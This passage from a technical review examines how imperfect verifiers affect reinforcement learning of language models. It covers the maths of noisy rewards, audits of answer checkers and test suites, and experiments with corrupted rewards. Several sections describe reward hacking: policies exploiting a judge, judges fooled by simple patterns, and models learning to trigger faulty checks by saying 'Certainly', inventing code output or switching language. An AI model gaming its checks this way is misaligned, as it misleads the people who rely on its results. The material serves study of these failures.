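Krasheninnikov and colleagues study what happens when one of the last two terms rests on a wrong model of the person. Every candidate reward then gets a very low probability from at least one source, and rescaling the products to sum to 1 can give a nonsensical result. For example, one source might give a 99% probability that the user wants an unreduced fraction and 1% that the user wants a decimal, while the other gives 99% to a reduced fraction and 1% to a decimal. Multiplying and rescaling these probabilities gives the decimal a probability of 1.

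They recommend falling back on a broader range of possible rewards. In one of their examples, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. Her assistant should consider every compromise between price and duration, and ask her before booking. But a system with such broad beliefs learns less about what to do, so their own method considers only rewards that fit behaviour between what the two sources imply.

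Two sources can still be better than one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining them narrows down the possible rewards whenever each rules out some that the other can't. It also cautions that, in a fixed environment, most data sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward.

### How random errors scale the learning signal

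Training doesn't decide case by case which answer is right. It averages over many verdicts, so a verifier can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose its errors are random, and let r* be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. A right response earns the reward with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP, so the expected reward is

E[r | r*] = FP + (1 − FP − FN) r* = FP + J r*.

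Subtracting the average reward removes the constant FP and leaves J(r* − s), where s is the share of the model's responses that are correct. The average gradient is therefore J times the gradient under a perfect verifier. At J = 0.54, it points in the same direction and is 54% as long. If J is negative, it points in the opposite direction.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that in very large groups, the gradient is J·σ/σ̃ times the clean one, where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the clean and noisy rewards. On a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, a verifier with J = 0.5 preserves 70% of the clean gradient if it makes only false negatives, but 22% if it makes only false positives, because the unearned rewards increase the standard deviation. On a prompt that the model solves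 95% of the time, the two figures swap.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a model of training over time. They group the responses to a prompt into a few recurring ways of reasoning, some right and some wrong, and follow the total probability p of the wrong ones. With one way of each kind,

dp/dt = −η (J/σ̃) p² (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, p falls to 0 and the model learns. At J = 0 there is no systematic change, and if J is negative p rises to 1. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate": at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as many steps but ends in the same place.

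They tested the idea on Python problems by randomly flipping the verdicts of a test suite. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems for two epochs, with groups of eight and no drift penalty, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | FP | FN | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
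| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning in every row. The claim about the endpoint is less certain, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, while the noisy runs were still behind. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested that claim by giving two smaller Qwen models noisy rewards on school mathematics problems and varying the number of responses per prompt. The accuracy gap persisted even with much more compute.

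A drift penalty makes the endpoint depend on J even in theory. In the earlier example with the standard KL penalty and b = 0.25, the probability of the answer 1/3 would end at 31% instead of 74% if the verifier had J = 0.54. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for penalized GRPO, which settles at a strictly lower accuracy when the rewards are noisy.

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, and the verifier without false negatives did worse. The standard deviation can explain this, since this model fails most of the problems. For a prompt that it solves 12.8% of the time, Bay and Yearick's update for groups of eight preserves 33% of the clean signal with false negatives only and 27% with false positives only. Rad and colleagues relate the gap to how fast errors disappear late in training, which fits less well because their formulas favour the verifier without false negatives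 at that stage. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also found that false positives did more harm, in a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose average on six benchmarks fell from 48.4 to 47.8 with 10% false negatives and to 46.8 with 10% false positives.

The model of Rad and colleagues also covers conflicts in which both answers are right and the verifier accepts both. In that case, the answer that was more likely at the start ends up with all the probability. SFT on demonstrations that end in 12/36 would make that form more likely at the start, so a verifier that accepts both forms would reinforce the demonstrators' habit.

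### Why a positive J is not enough on one prompt

A positive J means that the verifier accepts right responses more often than wrong ones, so a rejection always counts against a demonstration. Overruling the demonstration makes sense only if its probability of being right falls below one half, which requires

(1 − FP)/FN > a/(1 − a).

With FP = 0.01 and FN = 0.45, the left side is 2.2. If demonstrators are right 90% of the time, the right side is 9. This verifier has J = 0.54 and can train a model successfully, yet it would be wrong about four out of five demonstrations it overruled. If demonstrators are right 99% of the time, even the verifier with J = 0.97 would be wrong about two out of three.

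A weak verifier can train a model because random errors cancel over many samples. In the Python experiment, each verdict had an independent chance of being flipped, even if the model had written the same program before. An ordinary checker repeats its mistakes, so they don't cancel within a prompt. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong and the checker is otherwise perfect. On those prompts it rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong reference answer, so J between these two answers is −1. On the other prompts J is 1, so the average is 0.8. Training then improves the model overall, but on a tenth of the prompts it teaches the wrong reference answer if the model ever samples it, even where a demonstrator gave the right answer.

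### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, training can compensate for them. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to do this for classifiers trained on randomly mislabelled data: one replaces the loss with another whose average over the errors equals the clean loss. The *backward correction* that Cai and colleagues derive applies the idea to rewards, and El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula:

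r̂ = (r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN).

At FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.3, an accepted response gets a corrected reward of 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. A right response passes 70% of the time, so it averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1. A wrong response passes 10% of the time and averages 0. As J approaches zero, the corrected rewards become very large in magnitude and their variance grows. For example, at FP = 0.4 and FN = 0.5, an accepted response gets 6 and a rejected one gets −4.

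Cai and colleagues also propose a *forward correction*, which needs only the false-negative rate and is meant to recover the direction of the clean gradient. One suitable pair of weights is FN for accepted responses and −(1 − FN) for rejected ones, or 0.3 and −0.7 at the same error rates. Right responses then get an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.6 (−J), so on average training pushes down only the wrong ones. The false-positive rate affects the strength of this push but not its direction.

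GRPO cancels the backward correction if it comes before normalization, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift or positive rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the clean standard deviation. They take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the errors contribute:

Z = Var(r̂) − [s·FN(1 − FN) + (1 − s)·FP(1 − FP)] / J²,

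where they estimate s by the average corrected reward. At FP = 0.1, FN = 0.3 and s = 0.5, this is 0.67 − 0.42 = 0.25, exactly the variance of clean rewards for a prompt that the model solves half the time. With random errors added to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-0.6B reached 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with corrected rewards alone, and 77.9% with both steps. Clean rewards gave 78.4%.

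Most of their experiments use Dr. GRPO, which needs only the first step. The first three rows below cover GSM8K, and the last covers programming problems. In the last two rows, a reward model supplied the verdicts, and El Mansouri and colleagues estimated its error rates.

| Model and source of errors | FP | FN | Uncorrected | Corrected | Clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, random flips | 0.20 | 0.30 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 74.3% |
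| Llama-3.2-1B, random flips | 0.10 | 0.20 | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.02 | 0.39 | 52.5% | 59.2% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 9.0% | 10.5% | – |

In the second row, the corrected model does better than the one trained on clean rewards, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to a regularizing effect. Some of the gain may instead come from a better step size and drift penalty. Under Dr. GRPO, subtracting the mean cancels FP, so the corrected advantage is the uncorrected one divided by J, which has the same effect as a larger step with a smaller drift penalty. Gupta and Joshi raise the related concern that these runs left out GRPO's usual clipping. Restoring it in a short test improved the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

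Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the false negatives depended on format. With real verifiers, it raised the score by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Dividing by J also strengthens the verifier relative to demonstrations. Suppose the earlier mixed objective, with plain expected reward and a weight of 0.3 on imitation, uses a verifier with an average J of 0.54. If the demonstrated answer is wrong and the verifier's errors are random, the weakened reward leaves that answer with a probability of 79%, and the correction lowers it to 43%, as a perfect verifier would. If the demonstrated answer is right and the verifier always rejects it, the correction lowers its probability from 43% to 23%. A correction for random errors thus amplifies systematic ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026)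 found that such corrections gave no significant improvement when reference answers were wrong.

Some verifiers' rejections are reliable even though their acceptances are not, so there is no need to estimate both rates. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains only on the rejections. If the verifier never rejects a right response, a rejected demonstration must be wrong, however good the demonstrators are. If it rejects even a few right responses, the quality of the demonstrators matters again. The drawback of training only on rejections is that they show the model what to avoid but not what to write instead.

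In other cases someone has to measure the error rates. Cai and colleagues estimate FN during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected responses (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi). El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of GSM8K and altered the numbers in half of the correct answers, producing 747 right and 747 wrong examples. Mistakes made this way may be easier or harder to detect than a model's own. The number of examples needed grows as 1/J². By their bound, estimating J to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 21,900 examples of each kind when J is 0.1.

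Their 747 examples of each kind determine J to within about 0.11, which is accurate enough to rescale a gradient but not always to decide whether the demonstration or the verifier is right. If FN is estimated at 0.10 but is really 0.20, with FP at 0.01, the corrected gradient is 11% too small. For demonstrators who are right 90% of the time, the same error gives a rejected demonstration a 0.48 probability of being right, when the true probability is 0.65.

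## Audits: how often answer keys, demonstrations and checks are wrong

Auditors have measured how often demonstrators are right and how often verifiers reject correct responses or accept wrong ones, but seldom on the same prompts. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, found in a search that ran to September 2026. They conclude that which error is more common depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. When checkers that match answers make errors, they mostly reject correct responses. Ordinary test suites mostly err by accepting wrong responses, and models used as judges also tend to err this way.

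### Checkers that compare answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two model responses to each problem for *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the retitled version of their paper on verifier pitfalls. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 such labels, including some from a science dataset, and agreed closely with it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives each checker's recall, the share of right answers it accepts, on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The false-negative rate is one minus the recall.

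| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was about 0.99 or higher in mathematics and at least 0.98 in science. Precision also depends on how often the model is right, so a precision of 0.99 does not imply a false-positive rate of 1%. If a model solves 80% of problems and the checker's recall is 0.88, a precision of 0.99 means the checker accepts about 3.6% of the wrong answers.

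Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined only answers that a checker had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math, and a common rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 correctly formatted answers. Two other language models then marked the rejected answers, and both approved 87,000 of them (38.5%). A manual review of 200 of these approved answers found one mistake. The most common cause of the apparent wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

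The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. Since the model wrote about a million responses, the false-negative rate is roughly 10% if few responses failed the format check. Cai and colleagues measured a similar rate of 10.4% for a rule-based checker on the MATH-500 benchmark, with no false positives. In the earlier example, where demonstrators are right 90% of the time, mistaking 38.5% for the false-negative rate would raise the estimated probability that a rejected demonstration is right from 0.48 to 0.78.

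Xin tested four checkers without human or model labels by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop, so any rejection must be a mistake. Xin also included deliberately wrong rewrites, for a total of 43 kinds, and applied them to 4,990 reference answers to collect 307,420 verdicts. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites they were designed to handle. Two settings of the Math-Verify library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs, and in the default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections.

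The audit is better evidence of which answers a checker mishandles than of how often this happens in training, because models may rarely write the variants that a checker handles worst. For the same reason, its error rates aren't necessarily a lower bound on false negatives for real model outputs, although Xin describes them as one because real outputs also differ from the reference in harder ways. Math-Verify's default setting rejected 20% of the rewrites, but Huang and colleagues found that the same library, perhaps with other settings, rejected only 5% to 12% of models' right answers in mathematics.

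### Test suites and formal proofs

A test suite can only catch mistakes on the inputs it tries. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) raised the average number of tests per problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python exercises, from 9.6 to 764. The largest drop in measured pass rate among 26 models ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. One exercise asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. A ChatGPT program passed the original tests even though its last step could put the elements out of order.

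Extra tests also contain errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi compared the original and extended tests for MBPP, another set of Python exercises. They found that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the base model's samples that the extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of these samples were wrong programs.

Tests for larger programming tasks often reject good solutions. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and its tests come from the developers' own fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the audited problems and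 checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention in another 18.8%. One test file imports a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. The flawed problems make up at least about 16% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark on new models, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The tests can also accept wrong fixes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which, for 28.5% of sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. The attacker was searching for holes in the tests, and ordinary attempts may find far fewer.

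OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after an audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two reviews differed most over tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers gave as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Automated audits may therefore miss false positives in particular.

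Formal proof checkers almost never accept an invalid proof, but they can't check whether the formal statement captures the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks in the proof language Lean that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some faults made problems trivial or impossible.

### Judging models

Cai and colleagues also tested a language model as a judge on MATH-500. It accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.50, compared with 0.90 for their rule-based checker. If 90% of demonstrations are correct, one that this judge rejects still has a 69% chance of being correct. By contrast, the AceMath reward model in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments erred mostly by rejecting correct responses.

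Judges are most useful after a rule-based checker has rejected an answer, because they can recognise equivalent forms that no rule covers. When Huang and colleagues added a judge trained for verification to the Hugging Face checker, recall on Skywork-OR1 rose from 0.88 to 0.98, while precision fell from 0.99 to 0.98. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong judge helps most when answers are hard to verify.

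These rates describe ordinary responses. Some judges also approve responses that contain no solution, and Gupta and Joshi report that larger judges are not reliably safer. In Huang and colleagues' tests, simple patterns fooled judges in up to 77.9% of cases when the judges wrote out their reasoning, while judges that output only a verdict were much more robust. Adding judges helps less than expected because they make similar mistakes. In one study from the survey, nine frontier models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

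### Reference answers and demonstrations

For their audit, Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to compare each answer with the reference and not to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues also had models re-mark answers by comparing them with the reference. The reported precision of 0.99 therefore measures how well a checker compares answers, and a wrong reference answer would not lower it.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, from 2021, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten standard machine learning test sets. Error rates can be higher in reasoning data. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of its problems, and Zhu and Kang found annotation errors in 62% of the database-query problems they sampled.

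Gupta and Joshi also give an error rate of about 20% for PRM800K, a large collection of human verdicts on individual reasoning steps. The evidence for this figure is weak, because they take it from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which cites a comment on the dataset's GitHub page.

A demonstration can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, generated demonstrations with a version of GPT-3 and kept those whose final answer matched the reference. In a sample of these, 28% had faulty reasoning. Such rates depend on the model, the task and who is judging. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), raters marked the first major mistake in solutions to school mathematics problems. For a model trained with rewards for correct final answers, 12.1% of the solutions with right answers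 contained a reasoning error. The rate was 4.6% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 19.6% if one was enough.

Automating this check is difficult if the labels come from final answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared two ways of training a model to find the first wrong step in a solution. One used human labels from PRM800K, and the other used Monte Carlo estimates, which rate a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the reference answer. Training on the human labels gave an average score of 56.5, compared with 40.2 for the estimates, even though the estimated dataset was larger. A flawed step may still lead to the right answer, so the estimates can miss the same errors that an answer checker does.

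### Errors that both signals share

Many developers build demonstrations as Ho and colleagues did, by sampling solutions from a teacher and discarding those that don't match the reference answer. If the verifier later uses the same reference answer, every remaining demonstration passes the check, including any that are wrong.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and a teacher writes one solution per problem. It is right 90% of the time, and when the reference is wrong, it gives the same wrong answer 4% of the time. A checker that compares answers perfectly then gives these results:

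| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right, demonstration kept | 810 | 0 |
| Reference right, demonstration rejected | 0 | 90 |
| Reference wrong, demonstration kept | 0 | 4 |
| Reference wrong, demonstration rejected | 90 | 6 |

Before filtering, there are 186 conflicts, and the demonstration is right in 90 of them. Filtering removes all the conflicts, but 4 of the 814 remaining demonstrations are wrong, and the verifier will reward those wrong answers. The other 96 wrong references also stay in the reinforcement learning data unless the developer removes those problems.

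Sampling more solutions per problem increases the share of wrong demonstrations. If the teacher makes 16 independent attempts at each problem and the developer keeps one that matches the reference, almost all of the 900 problems with right references get a demonstration, but so do about 48 of the 100 with wrong ones. The share of wrong demonstrations rises from 0.5% to 5%, and the demonstrations still never conflict with the checker. Real attempts are less independent, so the increase would probably be smaller. To measure how often the two signals disagree, a developer should therefore run the checker before filtering and have someone solve a sample of both the rejected and the accepted problems.

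Shared errors in code arise in a similar way. Liu and colleagues' new tests take their expected outputs from the reference solution, as in the exercise on runs of capital letters. In SWE-bench Verified, the reference fix and the tests usually come from the same pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). A model trained to imitate the fix learns the function name get_annotation and passes the tests, while an equally good fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI found that the models it tested could reproduce some reference fixes from memory, and that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors had considered almost impossible. A demonstration may therefore agree with the tests because both contain an arbitrary choice made by the same developer.

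### Error rates during training

An audit scores a fixed set of responses, but a model's responses change during training. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker's recall was lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems and give more varied answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger shift for a verifier that works without reference answers. The share of wrong responses it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Both studies compared separate models, so they only suggest what might happen as one model improves.

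Xu and colleagues re-marked the responses that two 7-billion-parameter models gave during training and found that the rule-based checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all responses on average. They trained the models on 5,000 hard problems, selected partly because a stronger model had passed them only one time in four. This selection probably favoured problems that the checker marks badly, so the rate may not hold for ordinary training data.

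Evidence is mixed on whether false positives increase during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, an audit of 16 samples per task predicted where weak tests would reward wrong code, and the total amount of such code did not grow over 800 training steps. But in a study of rubrics (lists of grading criteria) for medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, with no such trend under a strong judge.

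A better score in an audit doesn't guarantee a better training signal. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which raised its average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that the Hugging Face checker had rejected. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge, while a run with the original judge showed no sign of this. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and deliberately trying to fool any judging model. Moya and colleagues use audits as a training signal. In their experiments with simple decision problems and a language model, checking only some of the responses reduced accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

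## Experiments with faulty rewards

An audit measures how often a verifier misjudges a fixed set of responses. To learn how such errors affect a model, researchers take a task with a reliable check, introduce known errors into the check, train the model on the resulting rewards, and score it with the original check. Most of these experiments leave out demonstrations, so they show what a model learns from faulty rewards alone.

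Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that models learned well from unreliable tests, while Zhu and Kang (2026) called noisy data "destructive". The two groups had corrupted their rewards in different ways, so their conclusions may not conflict.

### Random flips

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. For a random share of the problems, they inverted the reward for all four responses, giving 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones. Without inverted rewards, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With rewards inverted on 40% of problems, accuracy still peaked at 72.0%, but at 50% training failed.

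Failure with rewards flipped on 50% of problems fits the theory, because J is then zero. At 40%, J is 0.2, so the average update still points in the right direction. Llama-3.1-8B fits the theory less well, since Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4. Lv, Xie and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker reasoning and note that it did poorly even with clean rewards.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the response contained no code block. Each time a problem came up, they inverted every test verdict on all 16 responses with a set probability, the flip rate. Runs without flips scored 0.890 on 90 other problems, averaged over two late checkpoints. Flip rates of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one point, and a rate of 30% lowered it by about two.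 These estimates are imprecise, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At a flip rate of 50%, the best score averaged 0.599, still above the untrained model's 0.487, probably because the flips left the formatting penalty intact.

Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage. In the marble example, the three accepted responses would go from +0.58 to −0.58 and the rejected one from −1.73 to +1.73. If 20% of groups are inverted, the average signal has the same direction but 60% of its original strength.

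Errors that affected each response separately did more damage at the same rate. The table shows the best score for each kind of error at a 10% rate.

| What a random draw inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All verdicts on all responses to a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's verdicts on all responses | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All verdicts on one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
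| Each verdict separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

One likely reason is the groups in which every response is wrong. Such a group normally gives no training signal because its rewards are all equal, and flipping all its verdicts together keeps them equal. But if each of 16 pass-or-fail verdicts has a separate 10% chance of flipping, at least one wrong response passes 81% of the time, and if only one passes, it gets an advantage of about +3.9. Many of the entries come from only one or two runs, but they go against what Lv, Xie and colleagues expected. They had flipped whole problems because they thought separate flips would barely affect the final result.

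*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* sampled more responses per prompt and found that extra computation doesn't necessarily make up for random reward errors. This only indirectly tests the "rate, not fate" prediction by Rad and colleagues, which concerns more training steps. Sampling more responses per prompt makes each update less erratic, but it doesn't restore the strength that the errors removed.

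In the same experiments, which used GSM8K, false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. Rad and colleagues found the reverse on Python problems. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could explain both results, because it makes false negatives more harmful on easy prompts and GSM8K is probably the easier task.

### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time the problem comes up in training. Zhu and Kang started from a puzzling result in *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Rulin Shao and colleagues. Shao's group collected wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, then trained the same model with those answers as references. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of its accuracy when trained with correct references.

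Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong references and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form of the answer. To clean the set, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the references with those lists using Math-Verify, and had GPT-5 look for matches that the software had missed. They revised GPT-5's instructions until a manual inspection of 100 examples found no mistakes.

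This procedure removed 16.4% of the references and left 12,769 problems. If only 16.4% of the original references were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have contained unusually many correct references by chance, or some correct references may have remained after filtering, in which case the experiments understate the damage.

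After three epochs of GRPO with only wrong reference answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on AMC problems than after training with correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box, so most of what it learned from the wrong answers may have been formatting.

The average loss grew with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. First-attempt accuracy does not capture all of the harm, because the model trained on wrong references beat the untrained model on the first attempt, but its solve rate with several attempts per problem was up to 6.1 percentage points lower. Its answers to AIME problems were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 after clean training.

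Zhu and Kang attribute the loss to a "confirmation bias loop". The wrong references were answers that the model already tended to give, so it earned an average reward 149% higher than with correct references. Its responses also lost variety faster, which left fewer chances to discover the right answer.

Training with random integers as reference answers did even more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. This is surprising because a model's answer rarely matches a random integer, and a group of responses with no match provides no training signal. A possible cause is that a lone match receives a large advantage regardless of the reasoning behind it.

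With half of the references wrong, Zhu and Kang then tried Dr. GRPO, the forward correction with the true error rate supplied, and three other modified algorithms:

- DAPO drops groups whose rewards are all equal and allows larger upward steps.
- TIS adds to DAPO a correction for differences between the software that samples responses and the software that trains on them.
- SAPO adapts the limit on step size.

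None of the five methods beat plain GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks at once, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training on clean data. The forward correction is meant for random errors, which wrong references don't produce.

The final test used human errors in BIRD, a dataset of problems that ask for SQL database queries. Zhu and Kang took a sample of 600 problems and corrected the 62% that contained errors. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected samples, then tested them on problems whose answers other reviewers had already corrected. Models trained on the original sample were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the corrected one. The forward correction did not consistently help and left them 5.1 to 16.3 points behind.

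These losses are small for a dataset in which most references are wrong. A wrong reference can mislead a model only if one of the model's queries returns the same wrong result. Otherwise the problem is just wasted, which matters when there are only 600 problems.

### Rewards that ignore correctness

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, without any reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Cleaning the references doesn't explain this gain. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

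A random reward has an expected advantage of zero for every response, so it cannot favour correct ones. Shao and colleagues argue that the gains from random rewards come from clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each step, which amplifies habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. According to Gupta and Joshi, a later study disputes this, having found the effect of clipping too small to carry a signal and seen gains in some non-Qwen models as well.

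*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from faulty rewards to contamination, meaning that the benchmark's problems were in the model's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Contamination explains why a small change in the model's habits could raise its score so much, since a model that has memorised a solution may only need to switch to the format in which it will recall it. It doesn't explain how random rewards change the model.

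Lv, Xie and colleagues produced a similar effect with a reward that counted phrases. They listed 40 expressions that often occur in good solutions, such as "we know that", and gave a reward of 0.025 for each one that appeared, regardless of the answer. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose to 70.2%, then fell because the model kept revisiting finished solutions until it ran out of space.

This result changes how the experiment with flipped problems should be read. Clean training added 71 points, but about 65 of them were available without checking any answers. Correct rewards added at most about six more, and flipping 40% of the problems removed nearly four of those. These proportions are rough because they come from peak scores on single curves. Even so, MATH-500 scores from Qwen models can make a reward look much more robust than it is.

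### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that depend on how the model words its response, unlike random flips and wrong references. The task was to add and subtract numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where answers are easy to check exactly. They built faults into that check and trained two models for 500 steps on fresh problems, with four responses to each problem. The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems in one attempt.

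| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
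| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The systematic false negatives only delayed learning, because the models could drop the bracket and keep improving. A verifier that rejected every answer in English did not stop them either. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language.

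The tolerance for near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50, almost every response passed, so the rewards within each group were equal and the models had little left to learn from. The "Certainly" reward had much the same effect, since the models put the word at the start and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With the "python" reward, the models learned to write code followed by an invented output instead of doing the arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed.

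To predict which of these will happen, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in Sₜ,

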